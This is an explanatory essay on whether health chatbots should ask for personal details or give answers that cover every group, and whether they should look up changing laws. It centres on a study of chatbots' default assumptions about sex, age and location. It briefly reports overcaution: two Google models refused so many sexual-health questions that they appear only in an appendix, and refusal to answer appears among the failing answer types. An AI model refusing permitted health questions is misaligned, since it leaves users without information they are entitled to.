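# Answering sensitive health questions: whether chatbots should ask for personal details, and whether they should look facts up

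## The two recommendations and the arguments behind them

"Which is the best birth control method for me?" is an ordinary question to ask a chatbot, but the answer depends on the user's sex, age, medical history and location, which the question doesn't mention. A man's own options are mostly condoms and vasectomy. A woman can choose among pills, implants, intrauterine devices (IUDs) and several other methods, but her age and medical history narrow the choice. For instance, doctors generally advise smokers aged 35 and over against pills that contain oestrogen. If she is 15, the law where she lives may determine whether she needs a parent's consent.

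Such a question is context-dependent, meaning that its correct answer depends on personal details missing from the question, such as the asker's age, sex, location or medical history. On a subject like contraception, people often have reasons to keep these details private.

A chatbot's designers can have it ask for personal details missing from a health question or answer without them. If the answer depends on something that changes, such as state law, they must also decide whether the chatbot relies on its training or looks the matter up. In *Evaluating Biases in Context-Dependent Sexual and Reproductive Health Questions*, Levy, Sanchez Karver and colleagues (2024) recommended answers that cover every relevant group, so that nobody has to say who they are, and up-to-date outside sources for questions about changing laws. Their paper is mainly a study of whether chatbots' answers favour some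 groups over others. It covers each recommendation in a few sentences, and readers have to infer most of the reasoning.

### How a chatbot comes by an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text a word or part of a word at a time. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of numerical settings, called parameters, until the model predicts well what comes next. Anything the model retains from that writing about IUDs or Texas law is a pattern spread across these parameters, not a stored page it can reopen. A model's internal knowledge, which research papers call parametric knowledge, is what it can state from its training alone.

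The training cutoff is the date when a model's training data ends. The model's internal knowledge doesn't include later events until the developers train it further or replace it. In June 2022, for example, the US Supreme Court's decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* ended the constitutional right to abortion, and state bans followed. A model with a cutoff in early 2022, answering from internal knowledge, would describe a right that no longer exists, in the same assured tone it uses for settled facts.

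Retrieval can give a model information from after its training cutoff. The system turns the user's question into a search of the web or a chosen collection of documents, then adds the best-matching passages to the model's input alongside the question. The model writes its answer from both. Papers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It doesn't change the model's internal knowledge, so the new facts are available only while the passages are in the input. The search is also only as specific as the words it is based on, so if nothing in the conversation mentions Tennessee, the system won't specifically look for Tennessee's law.

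### Who brings health questions to chatbots

OpenAI's own counts of people who ask ChatGPT about health rose during 2026. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), which OpenAI published in January, reported that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide were about healthcare, and that one in four of the service's more than 800 million regular users, or roughly 200 million people, asked about it each week. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reported more than 230 million people a week in June, and its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported more than 300 million five weeks later. OpenAI changed its wording from "health and wellness questions" to "health-related questions" between the last two publications, so part of that final increase may reflect a change in what it counts.

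Polls of US adults also show that many use AI for health information. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June survey for the Pew Research Center in which 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. In May, the health policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Search engines and health professionals are still much more common sources. In a KFF (2026) poll from February and March, 32% had turned to AI for health advice in the past year, compared with 68% for search engines and 80% for health professionals.

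Most people who use chatbots for health information want speed. Embarrassment is a less common motive, though how much less depends on how pollsters ask about it. In the Pew survey, 18% of all adults, a little over half of those who use chatbots for health, had used one to get information they were uncomfortable talking about. In KFF's earlier poll, 36% of AI health users said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026) reports a survey, run with Gallup, whose questions were blunter and covered only the past 30 days. In that survey, 18% of users said they had been too embarrassed to talk to a person, and 21% said a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past.

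None of these pollsters reports a figure specifically for sexual and reproductive questions. The closest evidence comes from interviews by Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*. They spoke to 18 Americans, all assigned female at birth, who had asked chatbots about subjects such as contraception, menopause and abortion. Ten of them valued the chatbot as compassionate, nonjudgmental and private. This fits Levy and colleagues' assumption that people use chatbots to ask about stigmatised matters without repercussions from family or society.

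Levy and colleagues also expected people with poor access to healthcare to rely more on chatbots, but the evidence is mixed. Kikuchi and colleagues found that lower-income adults used AI for health less than upper-income adults did (28% against 48%). In West Health's survey of people who use AI for health, however, 32% of those earning under $24,000 a year had turned to it because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, against 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. All of these polls cover only adults, so they leave out 15-year-olds, for whom questions of parental consent matter most.

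### The privacy argument

Levy and colleagues observe that users with sexual and reproductive questions may not want to add identifying information. They hope that future systems will protect such users by "providing users with relevant knowledge without asking for additional information". Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The correct answers to some health questions vary with the asker's age, sex or place.
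2. A chatbot that asks for these details leads users to reveal them.
3. Revealing them carries a real cost.
4. A comprehensive answer, one that says what holds for each relevant group, gives each user what they need.

So the chatbot should give the comprehensive answer without asking.

The contraception question is enough to establish premise 1. On premise 2, people can decline to answer, but direct questions do seem to draw out personal details. Participants told Kaleva and colleagues that follow-up questions had encouraged them to disclose more, and one said that "ChatGPT is the only place where it would proactively ask me for information". On premise 3, 15 of the 18 participants had deliberately withheld something from a chatbot, such as a name, a symptom or a demographic fact. One wanted to ask about miscarriage but didn't, because she did not want to share it. Her case suggests that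 the harm can include questions people never ask, as well as data reaching people who shouldn't have it. Eighteen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, that a comprehensive answer gives everyone what they need. If that is true, asking for personal details gains nothing, and even a slight loss of privacy is reason enough not to ask. But if a comprehensive answer gives many people only part of what they need, someone has to weigh the worse answer against the loss of privacy, and the argument doesn't include a way to do that.

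The paper's own example gives some reason for doubt. Levy and colleagues write that the best birth control method depends on sex and age "among other factors". A page of text can cover both sexes and several age groups, but it is much harder to cover every combination of migraine, blood pressure, breastfeeding and plans for children, which often determine the choice between methods. Duke Today's *The Hidden Risks of Asking AI for Health Advice* describes a project that collected 11,000 health conversations across 21 specialties. The project leader's main worry is answers that are technically correct but unsafe because they miss important medical context. A comprehensive answer could have this fault if it were accurate for every age group but left out a condition that makes a method dangerous for the person reading.

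Levy and colleagues favor comprehensive answers for reasons of fairness as well as privacy. They define an unbiased model as one that covers all relevant groups when a question doesn't specify a group, so someone who thinks premise 3 is overblown might still accept the recommendation. But fairness alone does not rule out asking for personal details, because a chatbot that asked everyone the same follow-up question and then answered each person equally well would treat the groups alike. Only the privacy premises give a reason not to ask the follow-up question.

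### The retrieval argument

The second recommendation appears in the paper's limitations section. Levy and colleagues had judged the models' answers against the state laws in force at the end of 2023. They note that these laws are constantly changing, so that their results may date, and conclude that such questions "should instead be aided by up-to-date external knowledge". The claim concerns questions that turn on state law, and they did not test it: they gave the models no outside documents to work from. The steps are these:

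1. The correct answers to some questions change after a model's training.
2. The model's internal knowledge does not change with them.
3. Outside sources are current and correct.
4. Models use those sources well.

So a chatbot should answer such questions with retrieval.

The first two premises are close to certain for abortion law. Kaleva and colleagues recruited participants from 34 states. At the time of the study, 12 of those states banned abortion outright and 22 allowed it at least until viability. Before *Dobbs*, the constitutional right had applied in all of them. Mistakes about the law have practical consequences. One participant described a chatbot suggesting places in Texas to get an abortion, though they could not provide one because the state forbids it.

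Premises 3 and 4 are claims about how well search and models work in practice. A web page about a state's law can stay online and rank high in search results long after the law has changed. A model can also receive the right page but misread it, or answer from its training when the two disagree. Researchers call this last case a knowledge conflict, and Levy and colleagues cite several studies of it. The argument holds even if retrieval sometimes fails, as long as it does better on the questions at issue than the model's internal knowledge, which may be years old.

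The paper's best example of a legal error only partly supports the argument for looking facts up. Models answered the question "Can you get an IUD without parent permission?" by saying that minors in the United States need no permission. Levy and colleagues connect this error with a lack of up-to-date information. But consent laws differ from state to state, so that answer is wrong for some users even if the model's knowledge is current. The model also needs to know where the user lives, which it can't look up.

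### Two separate choices

Whether to ask for personal details and whether to look up facts are therefore separate decisions, and a chatbot can combine them in four ways. The table illustrates these with the IUD question.

| | Does not ask which state the user lives in | Asks which state the user lives in |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers from internal knowledge** | The user reveals nothing and learns that the rule varies by state. Any state's rule in the answer may be out of date. | The user reveals a location and gets one state's rule, as it stood at the training cutoff. |
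| **Answers with retrieval** | The user reveals nothing and gets the current rules for all states, then has to find their own. | The user reveals a location and gets one state's current rule. |

Together, the two recommendations put a chatbot in the lower left cell. That is workable for this question because organisations publish state-by-state summaries that a single search can find. Levy and colleagues gave their annotators one of these, the Guttmacher Institute's overview of the laws on minors' consent. Where no such summary exists, the chatbot would have to search for each state's law and combine the results into one readable reply, which makes the lower right cell more attractive.

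Retrieval probably helps less with the birth control question, because the medical facts about contraceptive methods change more slowly than abortion law. Whether the chatbot asks for details matters more, and on that point OpenAI has moved towards the right-hand column. When its physicians compare answers, they check whether the chatbot failed to seek further context when the case needed it, and the company says it is training its models to ask. A chatbot that strictly followed the first recommendation would score lower on that check whenever a physician judged the missing detail necessary.

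## Evidence that chatbots assume who is asking

A recommendation to give comprehensive answers only matters if chatbots don't already give them. Levy and colleagues suspected that they don't, and that a model with no personal details answers for the sort of person most likely to ask, which leaves everyone else with advice meant for somebody different. They tested this on models from 2023 and 2024, all since replaced, so their figures apply to chatbots of that time. Later researchers have measured similar assumptions in current models, mostly about which country the user lives in.

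### How the test worked

Levy and colleagues started with more than a thousand questions from two American advice sites. One is the blog of Planned Parenthood, a non-profit that provides sexual and reproductive healthcare. The other is Go Ask Alice, where health experts at Columbia University answer questions that people send in. They kept 187 questions, 116 from Planned Parenthood and 71 from Go Ask Alice, and named the set ContextSRH. By their count, 64 of the answers depend on the asker's sex, 106 on age and 55 on location. (Some depend on more than one of these, so the numbers add up to more than 187.)

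They compared ten ages (10, 15, 18, 21, 25, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70), two sexes and six US states. For the states, they used a study of Americans' political views to pick the three most conservative (Wyoming, Idaho and South Dakota) and the three most liberal (Massachusetts, Vermont and Hawaii). The main models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and two from Meta, LLaMA-2-70b-chat and LLaMA-3-70b-chat. For each model the procedure was:

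1. Ask the question with no personal details and keep the answer.
2. Ask it again once for each group, adding a sentence such as "I am 15 years old" or "I live in Idaho". Across all the questions this makes 1,518 further prompts.
3. Turn every answer into a vector, a long list of numbers, using a program called Sentence-BERT. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
4. Compare the original answer's vector *a* with each group's vector *b* by cosine similarity, a·b / (|a| |b|). The result is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, and lower as the texts diverge.
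5. Record which group's answer came closest to the original. A group's "percent win" is the share of questions on which it did so.

If the original answer is closer to the answer for a woman than to the answer for a man, this suggests the model was in effect answering a woman. If the model doesn't favour any group, each sex should be the closest match about 50% of the time, each age about 10% and each state about 17%.

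People also checked the original answers directly, marking every group for which an answer was correct. Levy and colleagues hired health workers through Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants, to mark answers to the questions about sex. Two of the researchers marked the answers for age and location, with summaries of state law for reference, and a group counted only if both had marked it.

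### Whom the answers suited

The human judges accepted the original answer as correct most often for women and young adults. The table shows the acceptance rate for each sex and for a selection of the ages.

| Group | GPT-3.5-turbo | LLaMA-2-70b | LLaMA-3-70b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 98.4% | 93.5% | 95.3% |
| Men | 83.9% | 82.2% | 75.0% |
| Age 10 | 53.8% | 63.7% | 62.2% |
| Age 15 | 88.7% | 79.4% | 76.5% |
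| Age 25 | 97.2% | 94.1% | 90.8% |
| Age 40 | 95.3% | 87.2% | 85.7% |
| Age 50 | 75.4% | 65.7% | 72.4% |
| Age 70 | 67.0% | 64.7% | 70.4% |

The similarity scores support the same conclusion. Depending on the model, the answer for a woman was closest on 58% to 63% of questions. Answers for the four ages from 18 to 30 were closest 60% to 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an even spread across ages. Among the states, the answer for Massachusetts was closest most often, 33% to 40% of the time.

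Levy and colleagues also describe what the original answers left out. When they told a model that the user was older, its answers to pregnancy questions mentioned less frequent ovulation and lower egg quality. When they said the user was male, the answers often switched to male anatomy or to birth control methods men can use. So a 42-year-old woman who asked about getting pregnant without giving her age might not be told how age affects ovulation and egg quality.

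Two Google models, chat-bison-001 and gemini-pro, appear only in the paper's appendix because they refused so many questions. Gemini-pro answered 66 of the 106 questions that depend on age. The answers they did give followed broadly the same pattern, although chat-bison-001's split between women and men was small, at 53% to 47%.

### How much the numbers prove

Percent win is the weakest of the measures because it counts a winner for every question, however small the margin. GPT-3.5-turbo's average similarity was 0.91 for women and 0.88 for men, and the six states all fell between 0.78 and 0.81. Women's percent win for that model was 60.9%, or 39 of 64 questions, and 64 coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. Levy and colleagues instead ran their significance tests on the similarity scores, which keep the size of each gap, and found a difference between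 the sexes for GPT-3.5-turbo and LLaMA-3 but not for LLaMA-2.

Percent win would also penalize the comprehensive answers the paper recommends. Even an excellent comprehensive answer to the birth control question would be mostly about women, because most methods are for women, so it would probably be closer to the answer for a woman and count as a win for her. Age raises a similar problem. A model told that the user is 10 may use simpler words and suggest talking to a parent, which lowers the similarity even if every fact stays the same.

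The results for the states show how far similarity and correctness can drift apart.

| State | GPT-3.5-turbo: closest | GPT-3.5-turbo: correct | LLaMA-3-70b: closest | LLaMA-3-70b: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 36.4% | 85.2% | 32.7% | 97.9% |
| Vermont | 7.3% | 85.2% | 18.2% | 100.0% |
| Wyoming | 12.7% | 87.0% | 5.4% | 97.9% |
| South Dakota | 5.4% | 72.2% | 25.4% | 89.4% |
| Idaho | 23.6% | 64.8% | 12.7% | 70.2% |
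| Hawaii | 14.5% | 64.8% | 16.4% | 78.7% |

For GPT-3.5-turbo, Idaho came closest the second most often but tied with Hawaii for the fewest correct answers. Wyoming had one more correct answer than Massachusetts. With LLaMA-3, Wyoming almost never came closest, yet the answers were correct for it 97.9% of the time. If the models answered as though users lived in Massachusetts, this did little to reduce accuracy for residents of Vermont and Wyoming.

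Correctness doesn't follow the political split either, since the models did well on conservative Wyoming and badly on liberal Hawaii. Levy and colleagues mention that Wyoming had not banned abortion and that Hawaii had stricter consent rules for children under 14. Plausibly, the models gave generic, fairly permissive answers, which happened to be right wherever the law was permissive, though this may not explain every score.

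The human ratings are better evidence, but they also have problems. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The two researchers scored between 0.64 and 0.78 for location, but for age they scored 0.37 on GPT-3.5-turbo's answers, 0.48 on LLaMA-2's and 0.53 on LLaMA-3's. Levy and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on age to the number of age groups and the lack of sharp lines between them. An answer counted only when both researchers accepted it, so the 67.0% for age 70 excludes answers that only one of them accepted. It is also unclear what a correct answer to some questions about pregnancy would look like for a 70-year-old.

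The researchers marked the age questions themselves because the health workers they had hired showed some of the same biases as the models. Some didn't associate pregnancy with anyone over 40, for instance. For the questions about sex, Levy and colleagues kept the hired judges but first asked them whether each question was relevant to women, men or both, and dropped those who gave answers such as that only women get yeast infections. This screening was sensible, but it means the remaining judges already agreed with the researchers on a point close to the one being tested.

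Health advice written by people can have the same fault. Khan and Vaidean (2026) note in *GPT-4 improves sex-specificity in cardiovascular patient education but may perpetuate gender biases* that patient materials on preventing heart disease often omit important differences between the sexes. Models learn from human writing, so they probably assume some default reader too.

The finding about sex is the best supported. Of roughly 62 questions, the judges accepted GPT-3.5-turbo's answers on about nine more for women than for men, and LLaMA-3's gap was wider. The finding that young adults get better answers than people over 50 is probably right too, because the gap is large, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

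Whether this amounts to bias depends on the standard used. Planned Parenthood's blog deals mainly with women's health, and young adults have more reason than 70-year-olds to ask about contraception. A model that answers for the most likely asker will often be right about who is asking. Levy and colleagues still count it as biased because they want every relevant group to find its answer. Their results show that many people did not find theirs, even if the model's assumption was reasonable.

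### Other ways of measuring the default

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) collected GPT-4o's answers to general questions that people had put to chatbots, without giving it any details about the user. Another model, Gemini-1.5-Pro, rated each answer's relevance from 1 to 5 for every group separately, so all groups could score well at once. The answers still suited young and middle-aged adults, Western users and people on middle or high incomes better than others.

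To check the automatic ratings, Malaviya and colleagues compared them with human ratings on 75 questions, 25 for each characteristic. The correlation was 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for income, and they say firm conclusions would require stronger agreement. Still, the age result is consistent with ContextSRH, despite using a different method and a much broader range of questions.

The default person changes with the task. *Unmasking Implicit Bias* (Tan and Lee, 2025) used nearly the same cosine method on five models, but had each model play a character in 100 invented social situations, such as a supervisor replying to an employee. The replies without demographic labels came closest to those for middle-aged, able-bodied, native-born white men with centrist views, whereas the default in ContextSRH was a young woman. Tan and Lee measured whom the model speaks as rather than whom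 it speaks to, and their situations were set at work, in school or in court, where contraception rarely comes up. They warn that cosine distance doesn't capture a reply's quality or appropriateness, so they added a separate quality rating.

A model may answer as if the user is a woman without having inferred anything about the user. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) describes tests that looked for demographic information about the user in models' internal activity. The tests found none in neutral conversations. When a conversation contained stereotyped content, the model's internal representation of the user shifted towards the matching group, even though the models almost never named that group when asked directly. A question about birth control might cause such a shift, or the model might just reproduce what most writing on birth control covers, and the user would get the same answer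 either way.

A chatbot's internal guesses about a user can affect its answers. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) reports a study in which participants could see a chatbot's guesses about them. The guesses about age, gender and education were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). When one man asked about outfits without stating his gender, the chatbot suggested dresses.

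### Current models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the ContextSRH test on models from 2025 or 2026. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, put 30 questions about sexually transmitted infections to GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, but they studied quality, safety, readability and stigma. It is therefore unclear whether current chatbots still answer such questions mainly for young women.

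There is much better evidence on whether chatbots assume where the user is. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used 60 short prompts about public rules that didn't name a country, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage". With no further instructions, the four American models used US rules in 29% of their answers to the English prompts. About 35% of their answers compared several countries, and another 35% were general. When Wang and Suresh told all seven models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts used US rules.

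So these models can often avoid assuming a country, but they are much less likely to do so when told to give only one answer. Telling them to answer "directly and concisely" barely changed the American models' use of US rules for English prompts, which rose from 29% to 30%. Language also had a strong effect. Without further instructions, the American models used Chinese rules for 43% of the prompts in Chinese and almost none of those in English, so a Chinese speaker living in the US could get the wrong country's rules. The prompts were bare phrases, though, and people with a real problem usually write more and reveal more about themselves.

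In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions such as "What is the legal drinking age?" in 12 languages. In languages other than English, the US answer appeared in 50% of replies. Coincidence would account for 26%, since some countries share the US answer. Much of the excess is fairly harmless, because in 17.5% of replies the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one, and a user would have no warning of the error.

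Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned models listed more possible answers, so they covered countries that share a language more evenly. But they repeatedly added the United States as the extra example, which increased their bias towards it. This complicates the case for comprehensive answers, because a model can cover more groups and still favour one of them.

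Their results suggest another explanation for Massachusetts's wins. Among countries that share a language, models favoured those with larger populations, and Massachusetts has about seven million people, more than the other five ContextSRH states combined. Levy and colleagues suggested that the state's fairly moderate laws might match what the models had learned, but its population could also explain the wins. Nobody has tested this, and the results for the smaller states don't closely follow population.

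*LUCid* (2026) reports a stronger default than Wang and Suresh found. Without information about the user, most answers to location-sensitive questions assumed a Western setting, and the models seldom asked where the user was. Some evaluations now treat such assumptions as errors. *WildSEEK* (2026) marks an answer down for presenting US rules as standard when the question names no country, unless the answer clearly states this limit or tells the user to check local rules. In medicine, *HealMed* (2026) checks for advice that would be unsuitable or unsafe for relevant groups, including those defined by age, sex, pregnancy and geography.

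The recent evidence on age is indirect. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbot set-ups in 32,555 simulated conversations with a model playing a teenager aged 13 to 17. It scored the chatbots on 22 safety criteria, such as not diagnosing illnesses and responding properly to urgent sexual health needs. The failure rate was 43.3% with no added instructions and 24.9% when added instructions stated that the user was 13 to 17.

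That drop fits the idea that chatbots treat users as adults until told otherwise. But the same instructions also required them to put teenagers' safety first, avoid romantic role-play and encourage support from trusted people, so a chatbot that had already guessed the user's age might have improved just as much. Separating the two effects would require rerunning the conversations with an instruction that gives only the age.

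The biggest gap in the evidence concerns sex, even though sex produced the clearest result in ContextSRH. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) has a set of everyday health questions that would suit a new test. One asks whether to take an iron supplement "just in case". The answer is usually no for a man, while a woman who menstruates has more reason to check her iron level. The set tests whether models that take speech as input give the right answer for a male or female speaker. It doesn't measure which answer a model gives without a voice to indicate the speaker's sex.

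A new test should also avoid assuming that the person asking is the person the answer is for. Levy and colleagues assumed this when they added "I am a female" or "I am 15 years old" to questions. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) classified real ChatGPT conversations about health in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that only 46% to 64% were about the user's own health. The rest were about a dependant or someone else, or didn't make clear whose health they were about. A father asking about contraception for his teenage daughter needs an answer that suits her, so a chatbot that fitted its answer to his age and sex would get it wrong, even if it guessed both correctly.

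## Answers that cover every group without asking

A comprehensive answer would work well for the father asking about contraception for his daughter, because he could read the part that applies to girls her age and skip the rest. The chatbot wouldn't have to know who he was or whom he was asking for.

An answer is comprehensive if a reader who knows the relevant details about the person concerned can find the correct advice in the text without telling the chatbot anything. The relevant details are those that would change the correct advice, and a group is everyone who should get the same advice.

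Levy and colleagues expect an unbiased model to cover every relevant group when the user gives no details. They would let the model tailor its answer when the user does give details, but the tailored information should also appear in its answer to the same question without those details. This serves their stated purpose of letting users keep identifying details private. For example, a girl who doesn't give her age gets a longer answer than one who says she is 15, but it includes everything the 15-year-old is told.

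Some other kinds of answer look similar. The table shows how each might respond to "Why does my yeast infection keep coming back?"

| Kind of answer | What it might say | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Yeast infections return for many reasons, including some illnesses and medicines. | It is true for everyone, but nobody can act on it. |
| For the likeliest asker | Vaginal yeast infections often return after antibiotics or during pregnancy. | It helps many women and tells a man nothing about his own case. |
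| Refusal | Only a doctor can tell you, so please make an appointment. | The user doesn't learn what to mention to the doctor or what to avoid until then. |
| Comprehensive | These causes apply to anyone, these to infections of the vagina and these to infections of the penis. | It takes longer to read. |

A generic answer is the easiest kind to mistake for a comprehensive one, because neither favours any group. But a comprehensive answer gives different groups different advice when they need it. If the correct advice is the same for everyone, a generic answer is comprehensive.

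### One question worked through

Levy and colleagues illustrate their test with the yeast infection question. Without personal details, the model described vaginal itching and a thick white discharge. When told that the user was male, it said the problem was common in both sexes and mentioned the penis and foreskin. So the model could give the information a man needed, but left it out when the question came without personal details.

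An answer for women only would draw on a source such as *Vulvovaginal Candidiasis (VVC)*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) treatment guideline. The CDC usually calls the infection recurrent after three or more episodes in less than a year, which happens to fewer than 5% of women. Antibiotics and diabetes can bring it back, but most of these women have no apparent underlying condition. In *Management of Recurrent Vaginitis*, Powell, Sobel and Muzny (2026) list steroids and raised oestrogen as further triggers, and suggest that inherited differences in the immune response explain some of the remaining cases. The standard treatment is a longer first course of antifungal medicine, then a weekly fluconazole tablet for six months. About half of women without a known trigger relapse after stopping treatment. During pregnancy the CDC recommends only creams and other topical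 treatments, because studies have linked even a single fluconazole tablet to a possible risk of miscarriage.

Men need some different information. Yeast is one cause of balanitis, an inflammation of the head of the penis. Patient.info's *Thrush in men*, a leaflet reviewed by doctors, lists diabetes, antibiotics and a weakened immune system among the risks, as for women, and adds a tight foreskin that is hard to keep clean and dry. Men whose infection keeps returning may need a blood or urine test for diabetes. They may also not have a yeast infection. The NHS's *Balanitis* lists soap, condoms, gonorrhoea and chlamydia among the other causes.

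Harvard Health says recurring balanitis may come from yeast passing back and forth between partners during sex. Patient.info agrees that this can happen, but says that treating partners who have no symptoms doesn't seem to prevent recurrence, and the CDC finds no data to support treating them.

A short answer for both sexes could read:

> It's best to have a test before you treat it again, because several other conditions feel much the same. Testing is especially important if you are under 16 or over 60, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have a weakened immune system. Antibiotics, steroids and poorly controlled diabetes make yeast infections more likely to return. If the infection is in the vagina, pregnancy and medicines containing oestrogen also raise the risk, though often there is no obvious cause. A doctor can prescribe weekly treatment for six months, which usually keeps the infection away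 while you take it. Fluconazole tablets are unsuitable if you are or might be pregnant. If the infection is on the penis, a tight foreskin or damp skin underneath it can let yeast grow back. It helps to wash and dry there gently, without forcing the foreskin. Antifungal cream usually clears the infection, and it's worth asking whether you need a test for diabetes. Partners need treatment only if they have symptoms. If you want a more specific answer, you can tell me more, such as which medicines you take.

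The answer is about 170 words long. Each branch names a body part instead of a sex, so it also works for a transgender man or a mother asking about her son. The answer leaves out drug-resistant yeasts because nobody can act on that possibility before a test.

Even this question depends a little on location. According to *Oral versus topical maintenance antifungal therapy for recurrent vulvovaginal candidiasis*, doctors in North America call the infection recurrent at three or more episodes a year, and doctors in Europe at four or more. The sample answer avoids the problem by recommending a test for everyone whose infection returns, though a British doctor might think some of those appointments unnecessary.

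The NHS already publishes an answer like this. *Thrush in men and women* describes the symptoms for each sex separately, then gives shared advice on treatment, prevention and when to see a doctor. But an answer can cover both sexes in one part and leave one out in another. The page's list of causes includes pregnancy and hormone replacement therapy but nothing specific to men, such as a tight foreskin.

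### How the branches multiply

The yeast question can involve three situations (a vaginal infection during pregnancy, a vaginal infection otherwise, or an infection of the penis), three age bands, and yes or no for diabetes, weakened immunity and recent antibiotics. Multiplying these options gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 combinations, though a few are impossible. The sample answer covers them all with two branches and a warning about pregnancy, because everyone gets the same first instruction and most of the details don't change what to do next.

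Such merging can cover many combinations of details in one sentence. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of CHADS2, a score that estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more score one point each, and an earlier stroke or mini-stroke scores two. A total of two or more means high risk. These five yes-or-no items give 32 combinations, of which 27 are high risk and 5 are not. One sentence covers all 32: your risk is high if you have had a stroke or mini-stroke, or if at least two of the other four items apply to you.

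Answers that cover every group work because readers can apply the rule to themselves. A law that differs across the 50 states might have only four or five versions, but readers can't tell which one applies to them without a list of the states. The answer still needs 50 entries, and someone has to keep them up to date.

Drug doses can be much harder to cover this way. Suppose a dose depends on three age bands, four weight bands and four levels of kidney function, which makes 48 combinations. If five other medicines could each affect the dose, there are 48 × 2⁵ = 1,536 combinations, depending on which of them the person takes. Some of these merge, since a dose per kilogram can replace the weight bands, and one dangerous interaction can rule out the drug whatever the other details are. But many people don't know how well their kidneys work, so they couldn't find their own line even in a perfect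 table. By contrast, the CDC's fluconazole advice for yeast infections fits in four lines: one tablet for an ordinary episode, two for a severe one, three and then a weekly tablet for recurrent infections, and none in pregnancy. Those four lines don't cover the important interactions with other drugs that the CDC also warns about.

When a symptom has many causes, the user often doesn't know the fact that the chatbot is missing. Powell and colleagues point out that yeast infections, bacterial vaginosis and trichomoniasis (a sexually transmitted infection) have overlapping symptoms but need different treatments. In one study they cite, 35% of vaginal swabs were negative for every infection tested. A chatbot could ask for the user's age, sex and state and still not know the cause, so its answers for different groups would all lead to the same advice, to get a test.

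Other symptoms need a longer conversation. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) observes that patients' questions are often short and lack critical details, which a doctor would draw out by taking a history. A doctor who asks ten yes-or-no questions, choosing each in light of the last reply, follows a single path. A comprehensive answer would have to cover every path, and there could be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) suggests something similar for medical claims, with the system generating a tree of clarifying questions and covering every interpretation in its output. This is realistic only if most of the paths lead to the same advice.

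Premise 4 of the privacy argument, that a comprehensive answer gives each user what they need, therefore holds for the yeast question but fails for a dose that depends on kidney function. Whether it holds depends on how many different pieces of advice there are and whether readers can tell which one applies to them, and the number of personal details involved is a poor guide to either.

### Whether models can write such answers

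Research on answering a question in several ways at once began with trivia questions. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) asked systems to find every plausible answer to a question and rewrite the question to fit each one. They found that more than half of the questions in a standard collection were ambiguous. In *ASQA*, Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) then asked for a single paragraph covering every reading of a question. They judged the paragraph by whether a user could work out the answer to each reading from it, which is close to the definition of a comprehensive answer.

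On 45 of these questions, the best system that wrote its own summaries covered 28% of the readings. People given a list of the readings covered 94%, but people who had to find them themselves covered 53%. So even for people, much of the difficulty is thinking of the readings. The systems are long out of date, but the human scores are still informative.

*What Is a Clarification?* (2026) notes that a question about *The Jungle Book* may refer to either of two films, but a model can offer both answers only if it knows both films. Similarly, a model that didn't associate yeast infections with men would not be able to include an answer for them.

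These trivia questions are ambiguous, unlike most health questions. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) separates an ambiguous question, which has several meanings, from an underspecified one, whose meaning is clear but which lacks facts about the case. The yeast question is underspecified. Nothing in its wording shows that a fact is missing, so a model can assume one without any sign that it has. Success on ambiguous trivia may therefore overstate how well models will do on health questions.

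Watanabe and colleagues found models making such assumptions. They gave eight models medical cases with some facts missing and asked whether each patient met the threshold of a score such as CHADS2. With complete information, the models were almost always right. When the missing facts could change the answer, the correct response was that it was impossible to tell. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.2 gave that response 11% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 gave it 57% of the time. The researchers examined 125 errors across all the models and found that 82% came from filling in plausible values, which is how a model ends up answering for the most likely asker.

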